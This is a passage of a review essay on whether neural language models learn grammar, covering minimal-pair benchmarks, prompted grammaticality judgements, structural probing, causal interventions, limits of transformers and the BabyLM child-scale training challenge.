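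Jaap Jumelet and colleagues published the widest benchmark, MultiBLiMP, in 2025. They used a program to build its more than 125,000 pairs, in 101 languages, from existing grammatical databases. Models did worse in languages with little text to train on, which counts against any claim that a model needs only a modest amount of language to learn grammar. The pairs mainly test agreement, so they provide less evidence about more complicated constructions, which researchers have mostly tested in a handful of European languages and Chinese.

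Sentence pairs are also hard to use on the strongest commercial systems, because the companies that run them generally do not let outsiders see the probability of a sentence. Recent results therefore come mostly from models that anyone can download. The largest recent study, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), used about 280,000 pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese. For English it tested GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model. The models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80 per cent of the English pairs. These pairs included many deliberately implausible sentences, so the figure is not directly comparable with the BLiMP scores.

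### What a pair measures

Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a simple n-gram model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP because the benchmark does not control for how often short strings of words occur, as Héctor Vázquez Martínez and colleagues pointed out in 2023. The table shows this for irregular verb forms, where the neighbouring words are often enough to identify the grammatical sentence. A high total score can therefore reflect a lot of shallow knowledge, so the sets that n-gram models fail are more informative.

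A related worry is that a large model might have memorised what it needs. Futrell and Mahowald's best evidence against this is an experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to the verb. The text fit both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun, because it had no sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". When tested on such sentences, the networks still preferred "is", as people would.

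Evelina Leivada and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2024. People can judge whether a sentence is grammatical without comparing it to a worse version. If a model's probabilities contained the same knowledge, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but no such threshold exists.

Hu and colleagues replied by working out what probabilities ought to look like if speakers know the grammar. They assume that a speaker starts with a message m and usually puts it into words correctly, but makes a mistake with some small probability ε, and that the mistake can take K different forms. Then, for a correct sentence and a version of it with one mistake,

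P(correct) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(incorrect) ≈ ε × (1 − ε)/K × P(m)

A correct sentence is about K/ε times as probable as any one incorrect version of it, where ε is how often speakers make a mistake and K is the number of mistakes they could make. The probability of the message cancels out because both versions have the same message. If speakers make a mistake once in a hundred sentences and there are five possible mistakes, the correct version is about 500 times as probable. The message probabilities don't cancel when two sentences have different messages, so an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge" because people write about one moon much more often than about several.

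The same reasoning rules out a probability threshold for grammaticality. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences, and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero is more probable than infinitely many of them. Hu and colleagues agree with Chomsky that ranking strings by probability mixes grammatical and ungrammatical ones. But they derive this from a model in which speakers do have a grammar, so the mixing can't show that a language model lacks one.

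Their data mostly fit the theory. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and the differences between them corresponded to differences in people's ratings, in both Chinese and English. The researchers also mixed all the English sentences together and tried five ways of turning probabilities into scores, some of which corrected for length or for rare words. When they compared a random grammatical sentence with a random ungrammatical one, the best score ranked the grammatical sentence higher no more than 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy on matched pairs was only slightly higher, at 80 per cent, so matching helped less than the theory might lead one to expect.

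Real pairs also rarely fit the formula exactly. In an example from Futrell's (2026) lecture slides, GPT-2 makes "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" only about 3.25 times as probable as "The key to the cabinets are rusty". This pair changes the subject instead of the verb, and "The key to" is a very common way to start a sentence, which probably raises the probability of the ungrammatical version.

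The reply to Leivada successfully defends the method, but part of her observation still holds. People can judge a single sentence, and no simple formula turns a model's probabilities into such a judgement. Either the model lacks this ability or it encodes the information in another form, and finding out which requires examining its internal representations.

### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Leivada asked three OpenAI models this question ten times for each of 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical. The models did better than chance on the grammatical sentences and worse than chance on the ungrammatical ones. They tended to answer yes, and their answers changed when the question was repeated. The 80 people who judged the same sentences were far more accurate and consistent.

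Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald, Gary Lupyan and two colleagues responded in 2024 by comparing the probabilities of the same sentences instead, and reported high accuracy. They argue that saying whether a sentence is grammatical requires knowing what "grammatical" means as well as knowing the grammar. A model that had never seen the word could know English just as well and still be unable to answer. This explains the 2023 results well, but it is less convincing for later chatbots, which can define the word and explain grammatical theories at length.

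Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It handled the first few and then failed in various ways. Asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a strange but grammatical one. It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. Given 16 sentences from the linguistics literature, it rejected all 11 that the researchers considered ungrammatical, but also three of the five they considered grammatical. It classified only one of ten borderline sentences as borderline.

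Some of these failures are hard to count against the model. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", but sentences of this type are famous because people accept them too. Readers also often fail to notice a missing verb in a sentence like the one about the doctor. One of the supposedly grammatical sentences, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", makes sense only if Saul is a prize. The researchers count "Who does Diane wonder whether Cooper likes?" as ungrammatical, while Everaert and colleagues accept "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?", which has a very similar structure. Many linguists find such questions better when they begin with a more specific phrase than "who", so the two verdicts may be compatible, but a model could reasonably get either one wrong. Murphy and colleagues concede that their sample was small and that they had no human scores for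 comparison. They also call o3-mini OpenAI's most sophisticated reasoning model, but OpenAI had released the full-size o3 in April 2025, months before they submitted the paper.

The failure to write an ungrammatical sentence is more informative, since most people could write one by shuffling a few words. It shows that the model is bad at following an instruction about grammar, though it might still follow grammatical rules well.

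In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentaries on their article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discussed one prompt that they admit is an extreme case. Murphy and colleagues had asked o3-mini to pretend that "glart" was both a noun for a kind of alien and a verb meaning "to please", and then to judge a string made up only of "glart" and "glarts". The string was modelled on "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Futrell and Mahowald wrote that even as professional linguists they were not sure of the answer. When they gave the prompt to newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had wanted, with a caveat about which noun would be the subject of the invented verb. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result suggests that some of the 2025 failures were specific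 to a particular model.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues for giving up some old ideas about how to evaluate knowledge of language. Futrell and Mahowald agree with him that the models' ability to hold long, coherent conversations is strong evidence of such knowledge. Conversation shows that a model has mastered ordinary English, but it is poor evidence about the rare constructions on which the theoretical argument depends, because they hardly ever come up.

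Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to both kinds of test because linguists designed them to reveal human competence, and a language model does not acquire language as people do. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, they argue, but that does not mean they fly by the same process. They accept tests of performance, and a comparison of probabilities can count as one, so their objection is to concluding from a good score that the model knows grammar as people do. The scores alone cannot justify that conclusion, but they can refute the claim that no system trained on text could behave as if it knew the rule.

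### Models as grammarians

Knowing a language and analysing it are different skills, and most fluent speakers can't draw a syntactic tree. Some researchers have tested whether models can analyse sentences as linguists do. According to Pohl, who wrote about the study for the University of California, Gašper Beguš and his team at Berkeley gave 120 complex sentences to several versions of ChatGPT and to Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked each model to analyse each sentence, decide whether it had a certain grammatical property, and draw its structure.

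Beguš and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons step by step, did far better than the other models they tested. It correctly analyzed both sentence structure and sound patterns in the style of Chomsky's theories. They suggested that o1 might be the first model able to reason explicitly about language as well as use it, and guessed that this ability came from step-by-step reasoning, because linguists solve such problems in a similar way.

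Murphy and colleagues dispute Beguš's finding. They found that o3-mini drew wrong trees and gave bad reasons for right answers. The studies used different models and tasks, so both sets of results could be correct. Even if Beguš is right, the finding has little to do with whether models learn language as children do. Large language models train on linguistics textbooks, and a model trained on Chomsky's work can apply his theory without itself working the way the theory describes. Futrell and Mahowald add that a model may use quite different internal processes to answer a question about grammar and to write a grammatical sentence.

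### What became of the two claims

The comparison with bigram models did not hold for later recurrent networks. The LSTM in the BLiMP study scored 80 per cent on agreement, while a model that could see five words at a time scored 60. In 2019 Berwick and Samuel Korsky proved that a simple recurrent network can do at least as much as a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with an added memory that lets it keep track of nested clauses. The proof requires the network to store numbers with unlimited precision. They also showed that with limited precision it can do exactly what a finite-state machine can, which is still much more than a bigram model can do.

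Later experiments gave mixed answers to the question that the 2011 paper left open about "Is the boy who was holding his plate crying?" In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks tended to learn the wrong rule, which relies on word order. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same data to predict every word in turn, and these learned the right rule. However, Berwick and colleagues' main argument was about what questions like "Can eagles that fly eat?" can mean, and comparing the probabilities of two strings doesn't test that.

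The claim about parasitic gaps is still in dispute. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir reported in 2024 that networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not learn these gaps adequately, though one network improved considerably when they added more examples. They took this to support the poverty of the stimulus, since the ordinary text evidently lacked something that speakers know. But Everaert and colleagues' claim was about huge collections of text, and a failure on small ones doesn't confirm it. One small piece of evidence against it is that o3-mini correctly rejected "Who did Tom talk with Sally after seeing?", where the gap after "seeing" has no second gap to depend on. The broader claim, that statistical methods applied to unanalysed text cannot tell good sentences from bad ones in such cases, no longer holds for agreement or for many fillers and gaps.

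The closest thing to a response from the 2015 group is the commentary by Bolhuis and colleagues, since Johan Bolhuis co-wrote the 2015 review. They argue against the models partly on the grounds that they are probabilistic and trained on strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald call this kind of argument the "String Statistics Strawman". They point out that a system can be both probabilistic and recursive, as grammars with probabilities on their rules are. They also reject the inference that a model trained on strings can only represent strings, because children learn from sound waves and end up knowing about more than sound. A language model could therefore contain hierarchical structure, but whether a particular one does is, they say, an empirical question.

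## Looking for grammatical structure inside the models

A model that prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" may represent the structure of the sentence, or it may rely on shortcuts that usually give the same answer. Psychologists have the same problem with people, but an open model is easier to study than a brain because researchers can read and change every number in it. They have used this access in two main ways. In probing, they train a small decoder to read sentence structure from a model's internal states. In causal intervention, they change an internal state and see how this affects the output.

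### Probing for sentence trees

Each layer of a neural language model turns every word of a sentence into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that depends on both the word and the words around it. Linguists describe the structure of a sentence as a tree, and in one common type, each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it comes right before "was".

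Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between vectors match distances in the tree. A vector also has to encode much besides grammar, so they looked for a table of weights, B, that would pick out the relevant part. The same B had to work for every sentence:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

Here hᵢ is the vector of word i, and the double bars mean length. Squaring helps because of Pythagoras's theorem. If "chef" is at (0, 0), "was" at (1, 0) and "store" at (0, √3), the squared distances are 1 from "chef" to "was", 3 from "chef" to "store" and 4 from "store" to "was", as in the tree.

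"A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations" (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether grammatical trees could be recovered from the word vectors of two language models. These were ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. Neither model was trained on trees. Hewitt and Manning used newspaper sentences with hand-made trees to train a matrix that transforms the vectors so that the distance between two words reflects how many links separate them in the tree. For new sentences, they joined the words into the tree with the shortest total distance and counted how many of its links were correct.

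| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next, without a probe | 49% |
| ELMo's word vectors before they take in any context | 27% |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained network | 60% |
| ELMo | 77% |
| BERT (large version) | 83% |

The first three rows are controls. A probe learns from human-annotated trees, so it could learn to parse by itself, and its score would then overstate how much syntax the model represents. The untrained network shows how well a probe can score this way, and the trained models scored much higher. Projecting the vectors from 768 or 1,024 dimensions down to 64 to 128 was enough to get the best scores.

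In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt put more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The decoded trees had mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but they kept the subject and the verb close together. He warned that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract, not whether the model uses it.

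### Does the model use the tree?

If models rely on the trees that probes decode, models with more accurate trees should do better on grammatical tests. Agarwal, Jian, Manning and colleagues checked this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), using 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe on each model and compared the results with its score on BLiMP, the benchmark of English sentence pairs.

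The probes' results had no reliable relation to the models' scores overall, and they did not predict the scores even on subject–verb agreement, where structure should matter most. The researchers also checked, for individual sentences, whether the probe had found the link on which the right answer depended, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success or failure in finding that link matched the model's success or failure on the sentence pair only 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

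The only significant relation was for words like "herself", which have to agree with the person they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrusted even that because of a control probe, which they had trained to recover how similar two words are in general, regardless of the sentence. Its results correlated strongly with the models' scores on irregular verb forms, so a probe that ignores syntax can seem to explain success on a grammatical test.

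These results are a good reason not to use probe accuracy to measure how much grammar a model knows. They are weaker evidence that models ignore the structure, because most of the models scored between about 78 and 86 per cent overall on BLiMP, which leaves little variation to predict. A model might also use structure in a form that these simple probes detect poorly.

### Changing the state of a model

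In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) directly tested whether a model uses a representation. Linguists have long held that questions, relative clauses, clefts and several other constructions share the dependency between a filler and a gap. In the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked", the filler is "the boy". A model could handle all these constructions with one mechanism or learn each separately.

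The experiment used pairs such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". After the first, a full stop should come next, and after the second, an object such as "him". The researchers ran both through a model and replaced part of the second sentence's internal state with the corresponding part of the first:

new state = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here b is the state for the sentence without a filler, s is the state for the sentence with one, and a is a direction, given by a vector of length one. The dot products measure how far each state extends in that direction. If b is (1, 4), s is (5, 2) and a is (1, 0), the new state is (5, 4), so only the part along a has changed. Training left the model unchanged and adjusted only a, to find the direction that best made the model predict a full stop after the sentence without a filler.

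To check that the directions worked beyond the sentences used to find them, the researchers applied directions learned on some constructions to others. They also applied them to two controls. One was subject–verb agreement, which connects words over a similar distance but involves no gap. The other used verbs like "ran", which can end a sentence, and "liked", which needs an object, and would have revealed a direction that simply made full stops more likely. They ran the experiment on three models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

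The directions transferred significantly better to other filler–gap constructions than to either control, at every position in single-clause sentences and nearly every position in two-clause sentences. This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because changing the representation changed the prediction.

Some results fit a general rule less well. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, even within a single construction, though that difference plays no role in the usual accounts of these dependencies. Directions from frequent constructions tended to work elsewhere, while some rarer constructions seemed to depend on mechanisms learned from the frequent ones. Directions learned on one-clause sentences also lost much of their effect partway through two-clause sentences and recovered only towards the final verb. The researchers had expected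 a fully modular grammar to carry over. They warn that they tested only English sentences made from templates.

The method can also mislead, because it learns the direction through training. In their reply to commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald caution that an overly flexible method can find structure that is not in the model, because the method may perform the grammatical computation itself. A method limited to a single direction has little capacity to do this, and the controls reduce the risk further.

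### Grammatical features shared across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90 per cent English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. They trained probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense in each of 23 languages, and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

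Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When the researchers deleted every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' accuracy on Llama fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64 per cent.

That shows only that the probes need the features. To test the model's own output, the researchers had it translate sentences while they held one feature at an artificial value. Raising the feature for plurals could turn a singular translation into a plural one. The researchers also checked the translation's other grammatical properties, which rarely changed. But for some concepts, changing a single feature was often not enough. They usually had to set a feature beyond its natural range, which sometimes produced nonsense.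 Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

This result is not evidence that the shared categories are innate, since a model that has to store many languages in limited space saves room by reusing what it has learned. The researchers also think the shared concepts probably lean towards English.

### Limits on what transformers can represent

Other researchers have tried to prove what a transformer can represent. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied two simple tasks. One was to say whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of ones. The other was to match brackets of two types, an abstract version of pairing "if" with "then" and "either" with "or" when they are nested.

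A transformer combines information through attention, which computes weighted averages over the input symbols. Hahn proved that, in a given transformer, changing one earlier symbol in an input of length n changes the final state by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. But if that symbol is the last unclosed bracket, changing it from round to square changes which closing bracket is correct. As inputs grow, the model's states for the two cases become almost identical, and its predictions approach chance. Hahn proved a stronger result for an idealised transformer in which each unit of attention looks at a single position: fixing a small share of the symbols can make them attract all the attention, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others.

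These theorems have not settled whether transformers can represent grammar, because they concern a transformer of fixed size and inputs of unlimited length. Hahn notes that for any maximum input length, one can construct a transformer that makes no mistakes. The theorems also assume that the model answers at once. The limit need not apply if the model can first write unlimited intermediate steps, as today's reasoning models do to some extent. An idealised transformer with unlimited steps can carry out any computation.

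People also nest clauses only a few levels deep. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved that a transformer with D + 1 layers can recognise correctly nested brackets up to any fixed depth D. Three levels would therefore take four layers, and the smallest GPT-2 has twelve. The networks they trained also handled inputs longer than those in training almost perfectly. Generative linguists usually reply that the limit on human nesting comes from memory and not from the grammar, but the same argument could be made for transformers.

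Hahn suggested instead that models too weak for the formal languages linguists usually assume may still approximate natural language well. On this view, part of the mismatch comes from the linguists' assumptions.

### How linguists interpreted the findings

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford who co-wrote the filler–gap study, took the most favourable view. In a 2025 talk that Rogers and colleagues summarise, he said that large language models "have induced many of the core constructs posited by syntactic theories". He added that the models point to new factors, and that the evidence in ordinary text is richer than poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments assumed.

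The models do not show which syntactic theory is right, however. Minimalism treats a filler as having moved from the position of the gap. Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar passes information about the missing phrase up through the tree, without movement. Both theories suggest that questions and clefts share something, so the filler–gap result favours neither. Hewitt and Manning's distance probe does not measure the direction of links, so it cannot determine whether "the" depends on "dog" or "dog" on "the", which syntacticians dispute. Hewitt and Manning considered this an advantage.

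Another finding fits rival theories equally well. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2021 study in which Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues found that being a subject is a matter of degree in BERT's representations. The subjects of passive verbs, as in "The cake was eaten", were represented as less subject-like than those of active verbs with an object. Futrell and Mahowald connect this with functional linguistics, which has long treated categories as graded. But generative linguists commonly analyse the subject of a passive as an object that has moved, so they would also expect BERT to represent it differently.

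At the same seminar, the computer scientist Siva Reddy proposed that researchers start from basic principles of linguistics and extract whatever structure a model has, rather than check whether it contains the trees that linguists have drawn. This would avoid building one theory's analyses into the probe.

For their own account, Futrell and Mahowald borrow the term "real patterns" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett imagined aliens who could predict human behaviour from the physics of atoms. They might predict that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they would miss the simple explanation that someone wants coffee. On this view, beliefs and desires are real because they make prediction much simpler, even if nothing tidy in the brain corresponds to them. Futrell and Mahowald say the same of grammatical subjects. A network's weights may implement agreement in a messy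 way, but a description of its behaviour without the concept of a subject would be hopelessly long.

They add that this may be why language models work, since predicting text well requires finding compact descriptions of it. They illustrate the idea with Stephen Wolfram's example of 3227/555, which is 5.8144144144… as a decimal. Anyone who notices the repeating 144 can work out that the millionth decimal is 4 without calculating the ones before it.

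The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman objected that Futrell and Mahowald might have the idea of real patterns backwards. In Conway's Game of Life, a standard illustration of real patterns, a few simple rules produce complicated shapes on a grid, whereas Futrell and Mahowald use a simple theory to describe a complex underlying system. Futrell and Mahowald replied that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so the belief is unlikely to correspond to any one thing in the head.

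The reply is reasonable, but it creates a problem for generative linguistics, because Chomsky's claim was about a system in the mind. If a grammar can be real without matching any mechanism, discoveries inside a model cannot refute it, but they also cannot confirm that speakers have such a grammar in their heads. Some generative linguists accept this looser position. Futrell and Mahowald quote David Adger, who compares the objects of syntactic theory to quarks and says linguists do not yet know exactly what these objects correspond to.

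Other linguists think the match between models and grammar is superficial. Murphy and colleagues concede that models capture "certain statistical regularities" but say they "do not infer grammar the way humans do". Their evidence comes from answers to prompts, which do not show what a model represents internally. The filler–gap study supports them better, because the rule it found works less well when "who" becomes "what", and a textbook syntactic rule would not depend on the word. People show a similar effect, though. They tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, and more strongly when the words overlap. A generative linguist would attribute that to performance rather than competence, but nobody can yet separate the two inside a model.

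The cognitive scientist Tom McCoy raised the opposite possibility, that models succeed because they have learned something like the formal structures of generative theory. Futrell and Mahowald say that this would be "a striking victory for generativism", because a learner with few built-in assumptions would have arrived at the linguists' representations. They regard it as a hypothesis to test, but doubt that the results will ever be clean enough to identify a single algorithm.

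## Training models on as little language as a child hears

Researchers test the poverty of the stimulus argument fairly by training models on about as much language as a child hears and checking whether the models learn the same grammar as children.

### The data gap

The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives 30 to 40 million words as an approximate upper limit by age three. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for five-year-olds that range from 6 to 60 million. At a million words a month, a child would reach 100 million by about age eight.

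Many large language models train on one to ten trillion words, according to Feng and Frank's *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). That is at least 10,000 times as many words as a child hears. A person who heard a million words a month would need more than 80,000 years to hear one trillion. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) estimates that someone learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

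The two kinds of input also differ in content. Children hear people talk about things they can see, which can help them work out what words mean. Scientific American described a 2024 experiment in which a model learned to match words to images from 61 hours of video and transcribed speech, recorded by a camera on the head of a boy called Sam. But blind children acquire language too, as Yang and colleagues point out, so sight cannot be necessary for learning grammar. Most of the experiments on grammar use text alone.

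### Two rules for English questions

The classic test case is the choice between two rules for forming English yes/no questions. One, which generative linguists call linear, moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "is" or "can", to the front. The other, which they call structural, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question for "The girl is holding a puppy that is asleep", even though it has two auxiliaries, because the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary. Only a sentence with an auxiliary inside the subject, such as "The girl who is smiling is hungry", can show a learner which rule is right.

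In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz complained that linguists had spent decades repeating Chomsky's claim that people hardly ever hear questions formed from such sentences, without counting how often they do. They asked anyone who made a poverty of the stimulus argument to state which sentences the learner would need and then show that children don't hear them. They also noted that children could learn from other kinds of questions. "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", from a recording of a mother and child, is evidence against the linear rule, which would have moved "was". Extrapolating from newspaper text, they suggested that a child might hear thousands of useful examples by the age of three.

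Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang, both generative linguists, replied in the same year with counts from speech to children, in which fewer than one sentence in a thousand was of the useful kind. To estimate how much evidence a child needs, they looked at the rule that English sentences must have a subject, which children learn at about the same age. The sentences that show this rule, such as those with an empty "there", make up about 1.2 per cent of what children hear. On that comparison, children heard less than a tenth of the evidence about questions that they would need.

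This argument is sensible, but it assumes that all grammatical rules need about the same amount of evidence. At five words a sentence, even a rate just below one sentence in a thousand would give a child almost 2,000 examples in 10 million words. Counting could not show whether a learner without inborn grammar would learn anything from them.

Children also find these questions hard. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children question a Jabba the Hutt doll, with prompts like "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". Yang and colleagues report that children younger than about four and a half succeeded 38 per cent of the time, and older ones 80 per cent. The children often said the auxiliary twice, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", but none of them made the mistake that the linear rule predicts. When Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland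 and Julian Pine repeated the experiment with other sentences in 2008, children occasionally did make that mistake. Children clearly settle on the structural rule eventually, but the claim that they never try the linear one is too strong.

### Networks that see only ambiguous questions

Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen tested the argument experimentally in 2018. They trained recurrent networks on sentences from a small artificial fragment of English, using two tasks, repeating a statement and turning it into a question. Some of the statements to repeat had a clause inside the subject, as in "The girl who is smiling is hungry". The statements to turn into questions never did, so both rules fit every question the networks saw in training. The researchers then had the networks form questions from statements with such a clause, for which the two rules give different results.

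The answer depended on the design of the network. Networks of some designs tended to learn the structural rule, although nobody had built it in, and did so more often when the language also marked subject–verb agreement, another clue to structure. In 2020 the three tried more designs and a second grammatical task. Almost every detail of a network affected which rule it learned, even details with no obvious connection to syntax, but only networks that processed sentences as trees preferred structural rules on both tasks. They concluded that a learner probably needs syntactic structure in its design to learn as people do.

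In a 2025 paper, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues kept the same data but trained transformers on it in five ways. One, as in McCoy's experiments, corrected the network only on the question it produced. Another required the network to predict every word in turn, including the words of the statements, as a language model does. Only word-by-word prediction reliably produced the structural rule. A likely reason is that to predict what follows "The girl who is smiling", a network must keep track of the fact that "girl" still needs a verb. It can learn this from the statements and then use the same representation for questions. A network that has to predict only the question gets much less of this training.

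Ahuja and colleagues also compared grammars by weighing how simple each one was against how well it predicted the training sentences, much as Horning's learner did in 1969. Transformers tended to learn the structural rule when the simplest grammar that predicted their data well was hierarchical, and tended not to when a grammar based on word order was simpler. So if the data are varied, a general preference for compact descriptions is enough, and the learner doesn't need a built-in preference for hierarchy.

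This is the best result so far for the view that general learning suffices, but the language was artificial, and its sentences were more orderly than parents' speech. Yang and colleagues, reviewing about a dozen studies of question formation, note that most of the successes relied on such data.

### Networks trained on speech to children

Aditya Yedetore, Linzen, Robert Frank and McCoy ran the test on real speech in 2023. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a large archive of conversations with children. The networks learned by predicting the next word, the method that had worked on artificial English, and they predicted the conversations well. But on questions, both kinds of network fit the linear rule better than the structural one. The method was therefore not enough when the text was transcripts of ordinary talk with small children. The remaining explanations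 are that transcripts leave out something children use, or that children have a bias these networks lack. A 2024 experiment by Yedetore and Najoung Kim gives some support to the first explanation, because networks did better when they also learned what the sentences meant.

Ethan Wilcox and colleagues had argued that the networks' success with fillers, gaps and islands weakened the case for inborn constraints. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir chose harder examples, two exceptions to island constraints, which speakers know as well as the constraints themselves. One is the parasitic gap. The other concerns clauses joined by "and", which normally allow a gap only if both clauses have one. "I know who Mary met and Bill ignored" is fine, but "I know who Mary met and Bill ignored Sue" is not.

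The networks Lan and colleagues tested included the two that Yedetore had trained on CHILDES, and those two hardly did better than chance. One network improved when its training text included extra examples of the pattern, so Lan and colleagues attributed the failure to the text rather than the network. If children learn the pattern from similar input, they must rely on something the network lacks.

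One good reply is that the result is about particular networks, and another learner with no knowledge of grammar might extract more from the same text. Lan and colleagues called their conclusion tentative. Adding direct examples is also only one way to supply what is missing. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained transformers on about 100 million words after removing every instance of the rare English construction in "a beautiful five days". The models still preferred it to scrambled versions, apparently because they had learned from related and more common phrases. A child could learn about parasitic gaps in the same indirect way, but nobody has yet shown a model that does so from as little language as a child hears. A 2025 study by Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues found that networks trained on 10 to 100 million words failed on two ordinary types of island under stricter tests than usual.

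### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, computational linguists including Linzen and Alex Warstadt have run an annual competition called BabyLM. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words and compete on tests of grammar. The organisers hoped to learn what makes human learning efficient and to find cheaper ways of training models. They do not claim that the results refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

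*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the rounds from the perspective of the philosophy of science. The first winner, a variant of BERT, the transformer trained to fill in missing words, scored 80 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to fill in missing words and to predict the next word, and scored 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million. The 2025 round limited entrants to ten passes through the data. The 2026 round kept that limit and added a combined track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

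Bazin and colleagues give several reasons for caution about the seemingly small gap between 86 per cent and the 89 per cent that individual people average. The human score rises to 96 per cent when several people judge each pair and the majority decides. Ordinary next-word prediction also does worse than filling in gaps, and a model of the GPT-2 design scored 75 per cent after training on 100 million words. Next-word prediction is the method closest to what a listener does, since children don't hear the end of a sentence before they guess the middle.

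The first round also tested whether models generalise by surface order or by syntax when the training examples fit both. The winning model trained on 100 million words showed a weak preference for syntax. Most other entries, including the winner of the 10-million-word track, preferred surface order.

The repeated passes are a problem for the comparison with children. Most of the models in the review went through their training text between three and ten times. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of practice, while a child hears each sentence once. In the second round the organisers defended unlimited passes by arguing that people can learn from their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offered no evidence for this. Children do remember some of what they hear, but they can't replay all of it word for word, as a model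 does on each pass.

Their other main finding is that training on text like what children hear hardly helps. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from CHILDES got the same BLiMP score as those trained on 4.3 million words from Wikipedia. Only about 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's training text was speech directed at children, and the 2025 winner of the smaller track used none. Ordering the sentences by difficulty, as parents were once thought to do, has not consistently helped either.

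Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children learn differently, since a good model of a child ought to respond to the conditions in which a child learns. This doesn't quite follow, because Wikipedia and a mother's speech might, as they mention, contain about the same evidence about agreement, in which case any learner would do equally well on both. They conclude more modestly, and with good support, that no model has yet learned English grammar to an adult standard from as many words as a child hears, so BabyLM does not refute the poverty of the stimulus argument. They add that it does not confirm the argument either.

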